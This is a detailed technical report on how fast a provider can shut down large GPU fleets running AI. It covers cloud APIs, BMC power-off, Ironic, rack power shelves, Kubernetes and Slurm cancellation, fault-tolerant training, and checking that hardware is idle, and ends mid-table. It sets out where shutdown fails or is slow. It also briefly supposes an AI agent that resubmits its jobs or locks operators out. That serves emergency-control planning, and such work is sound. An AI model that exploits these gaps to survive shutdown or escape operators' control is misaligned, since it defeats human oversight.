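Google marks a machine as "REPAIRING" if it has an internal error or its host is unavailable because of maintenance. After a successful repair, the machine returns to its earlier state, according to Google Cloud's *Instance lifecycle*. A machine that was "RUNNING" could therefore restart after the rest of the fleet has stopped. An operator can prevent this by stopping the machine during the repair, so a stop program should include machines with this status.

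A killed virtual machine can also fail to exit. Linux can't finish terminating a process while one of its threads is stuck in a kernel operation, such as a very long memory unmapping. The virtual processors may have stopped, but the GPU's device file can stay open until the last thread exits. This would delay the reset that normally follows when the file closes, and a program looping on the GPU could keep running.

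Sometimes the GPU doesn't respond to a reset. The host can then try to reset the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server, which may affect other devices that share that connection. If that fails, the provider has to restart the host or switch its power off and on. The provider shouldn't rent out the server again until it knows that the GPU works.

Customers usually can't tell which of these faults has occurred. On AWS, they see an instance that stays in "stopping" or "shutting-down". AWS advises them to force the stop or termination and, if the instance is still stuck several hours later, to ask for help on its public forum or open a support case. Customers can't use the bill to identify the fault either, since AWS stops charging as soon as an instance enters "shutting-down".

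A forced termination doesn't always complete promptly. In *My ec2 instance is stuck in the "Shutting-down" state* (2026), a customer reported that an instance had been stuck for more than 18 hours, even after a forced termination that skipped the operating system's shutdown. Another customer described a wait of more than three days in *EC2 instance stuck in "shutting-down" state for over 72 hours*. These reports don't establish how common the problem is or whether the customers' programs were still running. But in a fleet of 12,500 servers, even a 1% failure rate would leave up to 1,000 GPUs in this uncertain state, and several hours is far too long to wait in an emergency. The provider's staff could wait a minute or two and then cut the server's power through its BMC.

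## Powering off bare-metal servers

Providers normally force a bare-metal server to stop by cutting its power through the BMC. They have no virtual machine to kill, and they may have no software of their own on the main processors. Infra Controller, or NICo, is Nvidia's open-source software for running bare-metal clouds. Its design principles, according to Nvidia's *Overview*, include treating the machine as untrustworthy and imposing no requirements on its operating system.

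The provider needs a controller that works whatever the customer's software is doing. A baseboard management controller (BMC) works even when the server is off, according to Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. Providers normally connect BMCs to a separate management network that carries no customer traffic.

Some servers also have a controller card, such as AWS's Nitro or a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor. In NICo, the DPU isolates a server from other customers and the BMC turns it on and off. If the power command fails, isolation can still cut the server off from the rest of the fleet, but a program that needs only the server's own GPUs can keep running. AWS offers bare-metal instances on Nitro hardware (*Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System*) but publishes little about how it switches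 those servers off.

A controller card may stay on after the server is off. Nvidia says the main processor on its BlueField DPU has no fully off state and goes into low-power standby when shut down. A reply from the card therefore doesn't show that the server is still running.

### Redfish and IPMI

Most current BMCs accept commands through Redfish, a standard from the industry body DMTF. DMTF's *DSP0266 1.19.0* defines it as a web-style interface, in which a program reads and changes the server's settings at fixed addresses on the BMC. A power-off has four steps:

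1. The program signs in and finds the server in the BMC's list of systems. On one of Nvidia's four-GPU GB200 servers, the entry is "System_0".
2. It sends that system a Reset action, with the type GracefulShutdown or ForceOff.
3. The BMC replies that it has accepted the task.
4. The program waits and then reads the system's PowerState, repeating this until the value is "Off".

Lenovo's *POST* recommends waiting five seconds before the first reading. GracefulShutdown, like the shutdown signal to a virtual machine, relies on the operating system to carry it out. ForceOff cuts the power immediately, according to Nvidia's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray*. The GPUs normally lose power, and everything in their memory, with the rest of the server. This avoids the GPU reset and slow memory teardown involved in stopping a virtual machine.

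A PowerState of "Off" is better evidence that a server is off than a cloud API's status field because it comes from the server's own hardware, but it can be out of date. *Extend power sync timeout for Ericsson SDI* (Kreger, 2020) describes a system whose Redfish interface returned cached values and typically took more than 30 seconds to update them. A program that checks after five seconds and gives up would record that such a server had failed to power off.

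The BMC also has a setting that controls whether the server stays off, turns on, or goes back to its previous state when power returns after a cut. A provider that might later cut power to the whole rack should set this to "always off" while the BMC still responds. Otherwise, some servers could start again when the power returns.

With IPMI, the older standard, powering off a server takes only a short command, "chassis power off". IPMI sends messages over UDP, a network protocol that doesn't resend lost packets, so the program has to retry if no reply arrives. OpenStack's *Power Synchronization* says that packet loss on the sender's side causes high retry rates in large IPMI deployments.

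IPMI could be a backup when a BMC's Redfish software has failed, but Nvidia recommends disabling it for security if it isn't needed. Fleets with servers from different vendors may need both protocols. ocs-ci's *IBM HCI Manual Node Power Operations* uses IPMI for Lenovo servers and Redfish for Dell servers, and begins by checking that the BMC responds to a ping.

### Thousands of servers with OpenStack Ironic

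The large cloud providers don't publish their tools for sending power commands to thousands of BMCs. The best-documented open example is Ironic, the bare-metal manager of the OpenStack cloud software. *Automated Management of a 10 000 node bare metal fleet in CERN IT* describes its use at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on a fleet close in size to the reference fleet.

An Ironic process called a conductor receives each request, locks the server's record and gives the job to a worker thread, according to OpenDev, which hosts Ironic's code. A conductor has 300 worker threads by default, of which up to nine do internal work. The values in OpenStack's *Sample Configuration File* allow 60 seconds for a power change and 600 for a "soft" power-off, which asks the operating system to shut down. With about 290 threads available, the reference fleet's 12,500 servers would take:

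| Time each power-off occupies a thread | One conductor | Ten conductors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s (assumed, for a quick forced power-off) | 7 min 11 s | 43 s |
| 60 s (default timeout) | 43 min | 4 min 19 s |
| 600 s (default soft timeout) | 7 h 11 min | 43 min |

An operator with one conductor should therefore avoid the soft power-off option, since unresponsive servers could delay the others for hours. The sender also has to pace its requests. When all its threads are busy, a conductor rejects new requests with HTTP status 503 instead of queuing them, according to Ironic's release notes.

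The threads may be busy with other work when the emergency starts. In *Add a reserved workers pool (5% by default)*, Tantsur reports that routine status messages had occupied every thread, blocking all commands that needed a conductor. He reserved 5% of the threads, or 15 per conductor, for requests from operators, so that operators could still "outright power off some nodes". If only those 15 threads were available, a single conductor would need about 2 hours and 19 minutes to power off the fleet, at ten seconds per server.

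Ironic also checks every two minutes whether each server's power state matches its database. If they differ, by default it changes the server's power state to match the database, so it could turn servers back on after staff turned them off directly through their BMCs. Staff can prevent this by changing that default, which doesn't require restarting Ironic, or by putting the servers into maintenance mode, which exempts them from the check.

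In a large fleet, the check takes far longer than two minutes. It uses eight threads per conductor, so if each BMC answers in one second, a single conductor needs 26 minutes to check 12,500 servers. If 1% of the BMCs don't answer and each occupies a thread for 60 seconds, the check takes about 42 minutes. Kreger (2025), in *Coming Soon*, recommends shorter timeouts, such as 30 seconds instead of 60, because a thread can't do other work while it waits. Some operators instead lengthen their timeouts to avoid failures.

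Deleting the servers would be much slower than powering them off. After a deletion, Ironic normally cleans the server, for example by erasing its disks. By default, it cleans at most 50 servers at a time and rejects further requests until a place is free. If cleaning took 30 minutes per server, the fleet would need 250 rounds, or more than five days, and servers still waiting to be cleaned would keep running. An operator should therefore power off the whole fleet before deleting it.

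### Racks of 72 GPUs

Each of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems fills a rack. Lenovo's *Rack front view* describes the GB300 version, which has 18 compute trays (the four-GPU servers), nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to each other, and six or eight power shelves that supply the rack. Two management switches connect the trays to the management network. The four-GPU variant of the reference fleet has 25,000 compute trays in about 1,389 racks.

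NICo can turn off one tray, a chosen group of trays or a whole rack, and a single API call can turn off every rack at a site. According to Nvidia's *Rack-Level Administration*, a typical sequence turns off the compute trays first, then the switch trays, then the power shelves, and waits at each stage until everything in it is off. Computation ends when the compute trays are off, so an operator who needs to stop it quickly can leave the switch trays and power shelves for later.

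A single unresponsive tray can delay its rack's whole power-off sequence. If 1% of compute trays, scattered at random, don't respond, the chance that an 18-tray rack has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or 16.5%. About 230 racks would then be stuck at the first stage. Most of their GPUs would be off, but their power shelves would still be supplying the trays that had failed to stop.

Nvidia's Rack Management Service, which is due to become part of NICo, also locks a rack during a power operation. It rejects a second rack-wide command until the first has finished, according to Nvidia's *Power Control*. An operator who starts with a graceful shutdown might therefore have to wait before forcing the rack off, so it is safer to send the forced command first. The service reports a batch as successful only if every tray succeeded, so the program has to read the individual results to find the failures.

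An operator can stop a tray whose BMC doesn't respond by switching off the rack's power shelves, which have their own controllers. The operator has to switch off every shelf, because the power supplies are redundant. Nvidia's *Power Supply Replacement* describes a rack that can keep running on four healthy shelves. With eight shelves per rack, turning off the racks with unresponsive trays would take about 1,840 commands, and turning off the whole fleet would take about 11,100.

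The power shelves can be switched off in parallel. Nvidia's *Rack Reboot Sequence* then calls for waiting three to five minutes while the power supplies' capacitors discharge, then pinging the BMCs to confirm that they are unreachable. The GPUs probably stop much sooner, since a working rack would drain the capacitors quickly. The ping can't confirm that a tray has lost power if its BMC was already unreachable, but if the BMCs on all the other trays become unreachable too, the rack has almost certainly lost power.

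Undoing a mistaken power cut takes longer. Nvidia's instructions include at least nine minutes of waiting while the BMCs, switches and compute trays start up. Staff then have to set up the connections between the GPUs again. Cutting power to whole racks also removes a large electrical load at once, which can disturb the data centre's power and cooling.

### Stop times at AWS and Oracle

AWS confirms that bare-metal and GPU instances take longer to stop than others, but does not say how much longer. In a support article, it attributes the delay to extra cleanup, which can continue after the operating system has shut down.

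The only specific shutdown time found for bare metal on AWS is for Apple Mac servers. An answer to the customer question *EC2 instance mac2.metal stuck in "shutting-down" state* says shutdown takes about 15 minutes, during which AWS erases the internal drive and updates the firmware. An ordinary AWS instance normally shuts down within a few minutes. The Mac figure shows how much time cleanup can add, but it can't be used as an estimate for a GPU server, which has different hardware and far more storage.

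Oracle's web console first sends a shutdown command to the operating system and cuts the power 15 minutes later if necessary, according to Oracle's *Stopping, Starting, or Restarting an Instance*. Google's default wait before a forced power-off is two minutes. If the whole reference fleet kept computing for Oracle's 15 minutes, it would do 25,000 GPU-hours of work.

Customers can skip this wait by ticking a box in the console or sending the STOP command through the API. According to Oracle's *Stopping an Instance*, STOP powers the server off immediately, while SOFTSTOP shuts down the operating system first. An emergency program should use STOP, although Oracle warns that an improper stop may corrupt data.

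Oracle reclaims a bare-metal server after its instance has been stopped for more than 48 hours, according to *Hardware Reclamation for Stopped Bare Metal Instances*. The instance still exists and can start again on a different server. Any evidence on the first server's local drives may be inaccessible by then, so investigators should copy it within those 48 hours or get Oracle to confirm that it will hold the hardware.

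### How reliable BMCs are

Published failure rates for BMCs in AI fleets are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from maintainers of management software who have had to work around faulty controllers. Faulkner (2025), in *Increase default sync_power_state_interval*, halved the frequency of Ironic's power checks, partly to reduce the load on BMCs, and noted that very little of the hardware is "perfect".

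Setting the retry time too low may crash older BMCs, which then need a hard reset, according to the help text for Ironic's IPMI settings on OpenDev. A stop program should keep retrying, but wait several seconds between attempts. Requests from monitoring software also compete with power-off commands at the BMC. NICo's monitoring service sends each BMC at most four simultaneous requests by default, according to Nvidia's *Redfish Workflow*. NICo also limits how often it power-cycles a server, so a provider should check that no such limit applies to an emergency power-off.

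A failed BMC doesn't usually stop the server. According to Dell's *Data Domain:警报*, a support page for storage systems, machines may keep working normally with an unresponsive BMC, although some shut themselves down. This is convenient for ordinary customers, but in an emergency the provider can't switch off a server that is still running in the usual way.

During a mass stop, an automatic repair system might treat a powered-off server as broken and restart it, so the provider should suspend automatic repairs first. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes automatic repairs at different layers that conflict with each other. It also reports that 49% of the field tickets studied involved faults that spread between layers such as hardware, firmware and job scheduling.

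An intruder who controlled the BMCs could make them ignore power-off commands or report that a running server was off. Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. Redfish allows access to the BMC from inside the server as well as over the management network, so a provider renting out bare metal has to make sure that customers can't use the inside route to take it over.

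### The last 1%

If 1% of the reference fleet's BMCs don't respond, 125 servers with a total of 1,000 GPUs keep running. A training job spread over the whole fleet would already have halted, but 125 copies of a model that fits on eight GPUs could keep serving users or working as agents.

The quickest remedies are remote. The provider can try IPMI if Redfish fails, or restart the BMC if it still accepts that command. It can also ask the customer to shut the server down from inside, if the customer still controls it. Meanwhile, the provider can use the DPUs or network switches to isolate all 125 servers, which would keep the models on them from reaching users or other machines.

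If none of this stops the servers, the provider has to cut their power from outside. It can use the power shelves in a 72-GPU rack, but in a conventional rack it needs power distribution units that it can switch remotely. HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets* notes that standard racks typically have two redundant units, so the provider has to switch off both. If 125 racks each had one faulty server, it would have to switch off 250 units, and any other customers' servers in those racks would lose power too.

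Some equipment requires a person on site. The circuit breakers on HPE's liquid-cooled cabinets are manual. On Lenovo's version of the 72-GPU rack, a technician can disconnect the main power cable, but pulling it out may take two people, according to Lenovo's *Remove busbar*. If four technicians worked separately and needed five minutes per server, including the walk between racks, they would finish all 125 in about 2 hours and 36 minutes. A single technician on a night shift would need more than ten hours.

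The time also depends on where the faulty servers are. In the four-GPU variant, 250 unresponsive trays could be scattered over 230 racks, or they might all be in 14 if failed management switches had cut off whole racks. Technicians need a list of racks and slots, because they can't tell from a cloud instance's identifier which machine to unplug. NICo can address a server by its position, such as "Rack A12 Compute Tray #3". A provider should keep a copy of the list outside the management network, so staff can still read it if the network fails.

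## Stopping jobs instead of machines

The methods described so far end a computation by stopping the server it runs on. An operator with access to the cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns programs to servers, can instead end the programs and leave the servers on. This is usually faster, because the scheduler already has an agent on every server and the cloud's limits on terminating instances don't apply. Two common schedulers on AI clusters are Kubernetes, which Google originally developed to run online services, and Slurm, which was developed for supercomputers.

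### Deleting pods in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in containers and groups containers that belong together into a pod. It calls each server a node. In a large training job, one pod often takes up a whole GPU node. An agent on each node, the kubelet, gets its instructions from the cluster's own API server, which is separate from the cloud's API. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a pod works as follows:

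1. The API server marks the pod as terminating and records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. The kubelet runs the pod's "preStop hook", a cleanup command that the customer can define.
3. The kubelet has a TERM signal sent to the main process in each container, which asks it to exit.
4. At the deadline, any process still running gets a KILL signal, which it can't ignore.
5. The API server deletes its record of the pod.

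A hook that is still running at the deadline gets two more seconds. Customers can give a pod a much longer grace period, but an operator can override it in the delete command. If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again.

An operator might set the grace period to zero and force the deletion. The API server then deletes the pod's record without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the programs have ended, and Kubernetes warns that they may keep running indefinitely. The list of pods would look empty, and the operator would lose the easiest way to find programs that are still running. A grace period of one second is almost as fast and keeps each pod on the list until its kubelet has confirmed the shutdown.

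If an operator deletes pods one by one, Kubernetes replaces them, just as an Auto Scaling group replaces terminated instances. To stop the pods, the operator has to delete or suspend the job that owns them, or set the job's size to zero.

### Cancelling jobs in Slurm

In Slurm, a central controller keeps the list of jobs, and an agent on each node starts and ends their processes. The "scancel" command cancels a job. According to ManKier's *scancel*, a copy of the command's manual, Slurm first sends a CONT signal to wake any suspended processes, then TERM. It waits for a period called KillWait, then sends KILL to any processes still running. KillWait is 30 seconds by default, according to SchedMD, which develops Slurm, but an administrator can set it as high as 65,533 seconds, or about 18 hours.

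One job can cover the whole fleet, so a single cancellation may be enough. If there are thousands of jobs, scancel normally sends the controller a separate request for each. The `--ctld` option instead sends one request for all jobs that match a filter, such as a user or an account. ManKier warns against running scancel in a loop, because a flood of requests can slow the controller down or make it unavailable.

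Slurm's agents forward messages to each other, so the controller doesn't have to contact every node itself. If each agent passed a message on to 50 others, three rounds would reach all 12,500 servers in the reference fleet.

Some processes survive even a KILL signal, usually because they are stuck in a kernel operation, as can happen when a host kills a virtual machine. By default, Slurm classes such a process as unkillable after 60 seconds and stops assigning new jobs to its node, but the process remains. In a March 2025 SchedMD support ticket, *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?*, a customer reported that Slurm had marked a node "Kill task failed" because a job did not respond to signals. About 90 seconds after the cancellation, an operator using the default settings would know which nodes need a forced stop.

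An operator can skip the 30-second wait by sending KILL immediately. This ends the running parts of the job but does not cancel the job itself, so the operator should also cancel it. Cancelling a job frees its nodes for the next one in the queue. A cancellation filtered by account covers both running and waiting jobs, but someone still has to block new submissions.

Terminating the instances without cancelling the job first could let the job start again on the remaining servers, if there are enough of them. Slurm treats a terminated instance as a failed node, and by default it may put a batch job back in the queue after a node fails.

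### Tests on 100,000 nodes and more

Cloud providers have tested Kubernetes on clusters much larger than the reference fleet. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes an experimental cluster of 130,000 nodes, twice the size that Google officially supports. Google replaced the usual Kubernetes database with one based on Spanner, its own distributed database, and used Kueue, a queueing program, to decide which jobs could run.

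The test had four phases. In the first, the cluster started a single simulated training job of 130,000 pods in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. In the second, engineers filled half the cluster with 65,000 low-priority pods, then submitted eight higher-priority jobs totaling 104,000 pods. To make room, Kueue preempted 39,000 of the low-priority pods in 93 seconds, or about 419 a second, while the cluster was also creating pods for the new jobs. In the third phase, a simulated inference service displaced the remaining low-priority pods and grew to 52,000 pods. In the fourth, the engineers halved the service, and Kueue readmitted the displaced training jobs.

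If each server runs one pod, deleting 419 pods a second would clear the reference fleet in 30 seconds and the four-GPU variant in 60. With a separate pod for each GPU, either would take about four minutes. Any grace period not already included in Google's 93 seconds would add at most 30 seconds. Deletions might go faster if the cluster weren't creating pods at the same time.

Two other events in the test were closer to an emergency stop. The engineers removed the entire 130,000-pod job after the first phase and 26,000 inference pods in the fourth. Massri and Różacki don't report how long either removal took. Preemption also stops jobs only temporarily, since Kueue restarts the displaced jobs when there is room.

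Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has supported clusters of up to 100,000 nodes since July 2025. A cluster that size could have 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025). *Under the hood*, by Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, describes the tests behind the announcement. The engineers ran one training job on all 100,000 nodes, then ten fine-tuning jobs on 10,000 nodes each, then a mix of fine-tuning on 70,000 nodes and inference on 30,000. The scheduler placed up to 500 pods a second, but *Under the hood* gives no speed for deleting them.

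They report that Karpenter, a node provisioner, launched all 100,000 nodes in 50 minutes and removed them in 70. That is about 24 removals a second, slightly above AWS's default limit of 20 terminations a second. At the same speed, removing the reference fleet's servers would take about 8 minutes and 45 seconds, so deleting the pods first could end the computation many minutes earlier.

Neither test measured how quickly thousands of busy GPUs stop. Google's benchmark builds on an earlier one with 65,000 nodes, which simulated AI work on machines without GPUs, according to GKE AI Labs' *Benchmarking*. Amazon's inference test used a real model with only about a billion parameters. Most of Amazon's nodes probably had no GPUs, since 100,000 of its eight-GPU servers would have had 800,000 GPUs. Simulated jobs have little to save and can exit almost at once, but a real job may take longer because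 it is writing a large checkpoint or is stuck in the GPU's driver. The tests are good evidence that a Kubernetes control plane can handle enough requests, but the servers could take longer than the control plane to finish stopping the jobs.

Ordinary Google Cloud customers also can't use the cluster autoscaler on GKE clusters with more than 15,000 nodes, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for planning for large GKE clusters*. A single cluster holding the 25,000-node variant therefore couldn't use it to replace nodes during a stop.

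### Training with a few servers missing

The GPUs in a synchronous training job work in lockstep, so if one server disappears, the others reach the next exchange of results and wait. Most training on Nvidia GPUs uses Nvidia's NCCL library for these exchanges. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds, so the whole job would halt within about that time.

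Each waiting GPU runs a small program that keeps checking whether the missing data has arrived. The program takes up only 4 of the 132 processing units on an Nvidia H100, but the GPU can still look busy to monitoring software. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 16 GPUs that made no progress for three hours while the utilization figures stayed at 100%. One GPU had run out of training data slightly early and started a different data exchange from the other fifteen.

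The waiting processes crash when a timeout expires. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the default timeout for NCCL is 10 minutes. Customers can change it, and the three-hour hang suggests that Kim and colleagues' job had a longer one. A broken network connection can also reveal the missing server sooner.

Large training jobs usually restart automatically, so a crash doesn't necessarily end the run. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a program at Meta that finds the faulty machine after a job fails or gets stuck. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that removes faulty machines, brings in spares that are already running and restarts the job. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes to recover. Connecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds of that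 time, compared with 17 seconds for a job on 16,000 GPUs.

Stopping a few servers could halt a large synchronous job for several minutes, but with enough spare servers, the job may resume before the operator has stopped the rest.

### Training that continues with fewer servers

Developers have a strong reason to make training less fragile. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure about every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If every recovery takes 10 minutes, the fleet does useful work only 44% of the time. To reduce this loss, they divide the fleet into replicas, each of which trains a full copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to stop and restart.

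The team tested this on about 98,000 H100 GPUs, in 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs spread over four data-centre buildings. Unlike the Kubernetes tests, this one ran real training on GPUs. When the team killed one replica, the other 11 stalled for about three minutes and then resumed at full speed per GPU. One minute was a timeout for detecting the failure. Another 90 seconds came from a bug and from a program that smooths changes in power use. They have fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay, and expect future stalls to last about a minute and a half.

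Other systems also aim to keep training running when hardware is lost. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemini 2.5, which states that training continues automatically on fewer groups of TPUs after a local failure. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that keeps training as machines leave or join by redistributing the model's parameters and adjusting the speed of the remaining chips. *Leto* (October 2026) presents a way to recover training in place on the surviving hardware. On a fleet that uses such software, stopping a few servers may not halt the work.

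The effect also depends on which replicas those servers are in. With eight GPUs in each server, one of Meta's replicas has 1,024 servers. Stopping all of them would reduce the training run's speed by a twelfth, but stopping 12 servers, one in each replica, would halt the run, because the servers within each replica still run synchronously.

An operator may not know which server belongs to which replica, but choosing servers at random works nearly as well. On average, about 37 random choices are enough to hit all 12 replicas. After 100 choices, the chance of having missed at least one replica is about 12 × (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or 0.2%.

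### Serving

If every server in a serving fleet holds one copy of the model, stopping 90% of the servers leaves 10% of the service running. The table shows how much work continues after an operator stops part of a 12,288-server fleet like Meta's, before any repair or replacement.

| Servers stopped | Fully synchronous training | 12 replicas, stopped one after another | 12 replicas, stopped at random | Serving |
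|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 92% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 92% | Almost certainly 0% | 99% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| 6,144 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 11,264 | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

Under AWS's default limits, the reference fleet would still have 92% of its serving capacity after the initial burst of 1,000 terminations, and it would take more than eight and a half minutes to get down to 10%. At that point, the remaining copies would receive all the requests, about ten times as many per copy as before. Users would notice long delays, but those GPUs would be fully loaded, and an autoscaler might start more copies.

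As soon as a Kubernetes pod starts terminating, its service's load balancers stop sending it regular traffic. But requests already in progress, including an AI agent's long-running task, can continue until the grace period runs out.

Very large models may need several servers per copy. Suppose each copy in the four-GPU variant fills a rack of 18 servers. Stopping one server in each of the 1,389 racks would halt every copy, unless the software could reload the model on the other 17. On AWS, the API could accept those 1,389 terminations in about 20 seconds, while terminating all 25,000 servers would take 20 minutes to accept.

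Reinforcement learning combines both patterns. Some GPUs run the model on practice tasks (these runs are called rollouts), while others use the results to train it. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes RobustRL, which isolates and restarts only the part that failed and preserves rollout progress. If an operator stopped only the training GPUs, the model would stop learning, but agents in the rollouts could keep acting. If the danger comes from an agent's actions, the operator should stop the rollouts first.

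### What to stop first

An operator with access to the scheduler should first block new jobs, then end the running ones, then terminate the machines. If the reference fleet ran on Kubernetes, the deletions would take 30 seconds and the grace period another 30, so most of the computation would end in about a minute. Slurm also waits 30 seconds by default, but there seems to be no comparable public test of a mass cancellation.

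The machines still have to be stopped afterwards, because anyone with the right credentials can resubmit the jobs while the machines are on. An intruder may also have started programs directly on a server, outside any pod or Slurm job, and the scheduler wouldn't end those.

An operator without access to the scheduler has to choose the order in which to stop the machines. Going building by building or rack by rack works poorly for training, because it removes one replica at a time and leaves the others intact. A random order takes no extra effort and would probably halt even a 12-replica run within the first hundred stops. If recovering from so many failures takes around 10 minutes, AWS could accept the termination requests for the whole reference fleet before training resumes. For a serving fleet with one copy of the model per server, the order makes little difference unless the operator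 knows which copies are causing harm.

Ending jobs is also easier to undo than terminating machines. Google's cluster started 130,000 pods in less than four minutes, and a large training job might need another 10 minutes to resume. Restarting the reference fleet's instances on AWS would take at least 96 minutes. An operator who is unsure whether an alarm is real could end the jobs first and decide about the machines later.

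A mistaken stop would still lose some work. Meta's system saves a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. Losing 33 minutes of work on the reference fleet would waste about 56,000 GPU-hours, worth about $640,000 at the price in Google's contract with SpaceX. A 30-second grace period may be too short to save a checkpoint before stopping, since Kim and colleagues' much smaller job needed about two minutes to write a 62-gigabyte one.

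### Who has access to the scheduler

The customer can normally stop the jobs itself. In Slurm, a job's owner can cancel it, as can the root user, Slurm operators and administrators, and coordinators of the job's account. In Kubernetes, the customer needs permission to delete the jobs and their pods. An AI agent that had obtained the same permissions could resubmit its work or lock the operators out, so the customer should revoke the agent's access before relying on the scheduler.

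A cloud provider may be able to stop a customer's jobs on a managed cluster, such as one on Amazon's EKS, because the provider runs the cluster's API server and the database behind it. It would have to delete the pods and reject requests to create new ones. Turning off the API server would not be enough, since pods keep running without it. Neither Amazon nor Google appears to publish a procedure for stopping a customer's jobs this way in an emergency.

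Some customers add their own scheduler to a managed cluster. Anthropic has one for its jobs on EKS, according to Jeedigunta and colleagues. If AWS deleted the pods on such a cluster, the customer's scheduler might recreate them unless AWS also blocked the scheduler's requests.

Many customers install Slurm or Kubernetes themselves on rented instances. The provider then usually has no login to the scheduler, and may not know which one the customer uses. It can ask the customer to cancel the jobs, but if the customer doesn't answer or has lost control of the cluster, the provider has to stop the machines.

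## Confirming that the hardware is idle

After sending the last stop command, an operator needs to know which servers are still computing. Checking their status through the cloud's API is quickest, but that status is only a database entry and may not match what the GPUs are doing. Measurements from the hosts and their power supplies are better evidence, but usually only the provider can read them.

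### What the API status proves

A large control plane keeps copies of its records on many machines, and a change takes time to reach all of them. Engineers call this eventual consistency. A program that reads a copy before the change reaches it gets old information. According to Amazon Web Services' *Programmatic access to Amazon EC2*, the work behind a request can still time out or fail after the API has returned a result.

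AWS warns that an EC2 instance may still be running after a terminate command has returned the error InvalidInstanceID.NotFound. This can happen when the instance is so new that its ID hasn't yet spread through the system. An instance that was terminated hours ago can produce the same error, so the error alone doesn't show whether an instance has stopped.

AWS recommends retrying requests after server errors but not after client errors, and NotFound is a client error. A program that followed this advice would drop the instance from its list, even though the instance might appear later. In an emergency, the program should instead keep looking the instance up, with exponential backoff, and resend the termination request if the instance appears.

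A list of instances made just after a burst of launches may leave out the newest ones. An operator who has blocked new launches should wait a few minutes, list the fleet again, and repeat until two lists in a row match. The operator can stop the instances already listed in the meantime.

Even an up-to-date status may not show whether the hardware is idle. "Shutting-down" means only that termination has been requested. "Terminated" should come after the host has reported back, but the large providers don't appear to publish exactly what a host must report first. If a host never answers, the control plane may eventually record the instance as gone even though it could still be running. A provider could avoid this problem by storing the time of the host's last confirmation separately from the status.

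### When billing stops

Customers may also look at their bills, but each provider stops charging at a different point.

| Operation | When charges for the server end |
|---|---|
| AWS stop or terminate | When the status becomes "stopping" or "shutting-down" |
| Azure power off | They continue until the customer deallocates or deletes the machine |
| Azure deallocate | When deallocation begins |
| Google stop | By the time the status is "TERMINATED" |
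| Oracle stop, GPU servers | They continue until the customer terminates the instance |

Charges can therefore end on AWS while the GPUs are still at full load, and can continue on Azure for weeks after a machine has powered off. Google's charges match the hardware's actual state more closely, but they still depend on the control plane's record. A customer who has reserved the capacity pays the same whether the servers run or not, so the bill can't show whether they are idle.

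### From the last computation to the next customer

Before the next customer can use a server, the provider has to clean it and check that it is healthy. Clearing the memory can be quick. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes a second, so overwriting it could take as little as 24 milliseconds. Overwriting two terabytes of main memory at 100 gigabytes a second would take 20 seconds.

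Disks take longer to erase. Overwriting 30 terabytes at a combined 20 gigabytes a second would take 25 minutes. AWS avoids this on its Nitro servers by encrypting the local disks and destroying the keys when an instance stops or terminates. This takes almost no time, but it also prevents investigators from recovering the data later.

Health tests can take the longest. Nvidia's diagnostic software for data-centre GPUs has several levels, from a check lasting seconds to a stress test lasting an hour or more. The longer tests run the GPUs hard, so a server may show high utilization and draw close to full power ten minutes after the customer has left it. After an emergency stop, the provider should postpone these tests until it has confirmed that the fleet is idle.

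Capacity Blocks, AWS's fixed-period reservations of GPU instances, give an idea of how much time AWS allows for the whole process. AWS begins terminating ordinary instances 30 minutes before the reservation ends, or 60 minutes before for UltraServers, the multi-server units that include its 72-GPU racks. It uses that time to clean up the servers for the next customer. It sends a notice ten minutes before the terminations begin.

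These lead times have to cover slow cases, so the computation probably ends much sooner on most servers. But they suggest that AWS doesn't count on having a GPU server ready for its next user within a few minutes of termination. The longer lead time for UltraServers may reflect the extra work of checking the connections between servers.

AWS also regularly terminates instances in groups when Capacity Blocks expire. All blocks end at 11:30 UTC, and AWS begins terminating the ordinary instances in every expiring block at 11:00. But one block holds at most 64 instances, and the reference fleet would fill 196 blocks. AWS doesn't appear to publish how many blocks expire on a typical day or how long the last instance takes to terminate.

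### Signs of an idle GPU

Most Nvidia tools display utilization as the share of a short sampling period, at most a second, during which at least one program was running on the GPU. This figure doesn't measure how much of the chip is in use, so a GPU waiting for a missing server can show 100%, as happened in the three-hour hang that Kim and colleagues reported.

A utilization reading of zero can also mislead. A GPU with a model loaded but no requests to serve shows almost no utilization, yet it will start work within milliseconds of the next request. Confirming a stop therefore requires evidence that the customer's program has exited, as well as evidence that the GPU is idle.

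The provider usually can't read this counter on a running instance because the guest controls the GPU and its driver. An intruder who controlled the guest could also falsify the figures it reports. Once the host has taken the GPU back and reset it, the provider can load its own driver and get a figure the customer's software can't influence.

| Sign | Can the provider read it without the guest? | Why it may look busy after the work ends | Why it may look idle while work continues |
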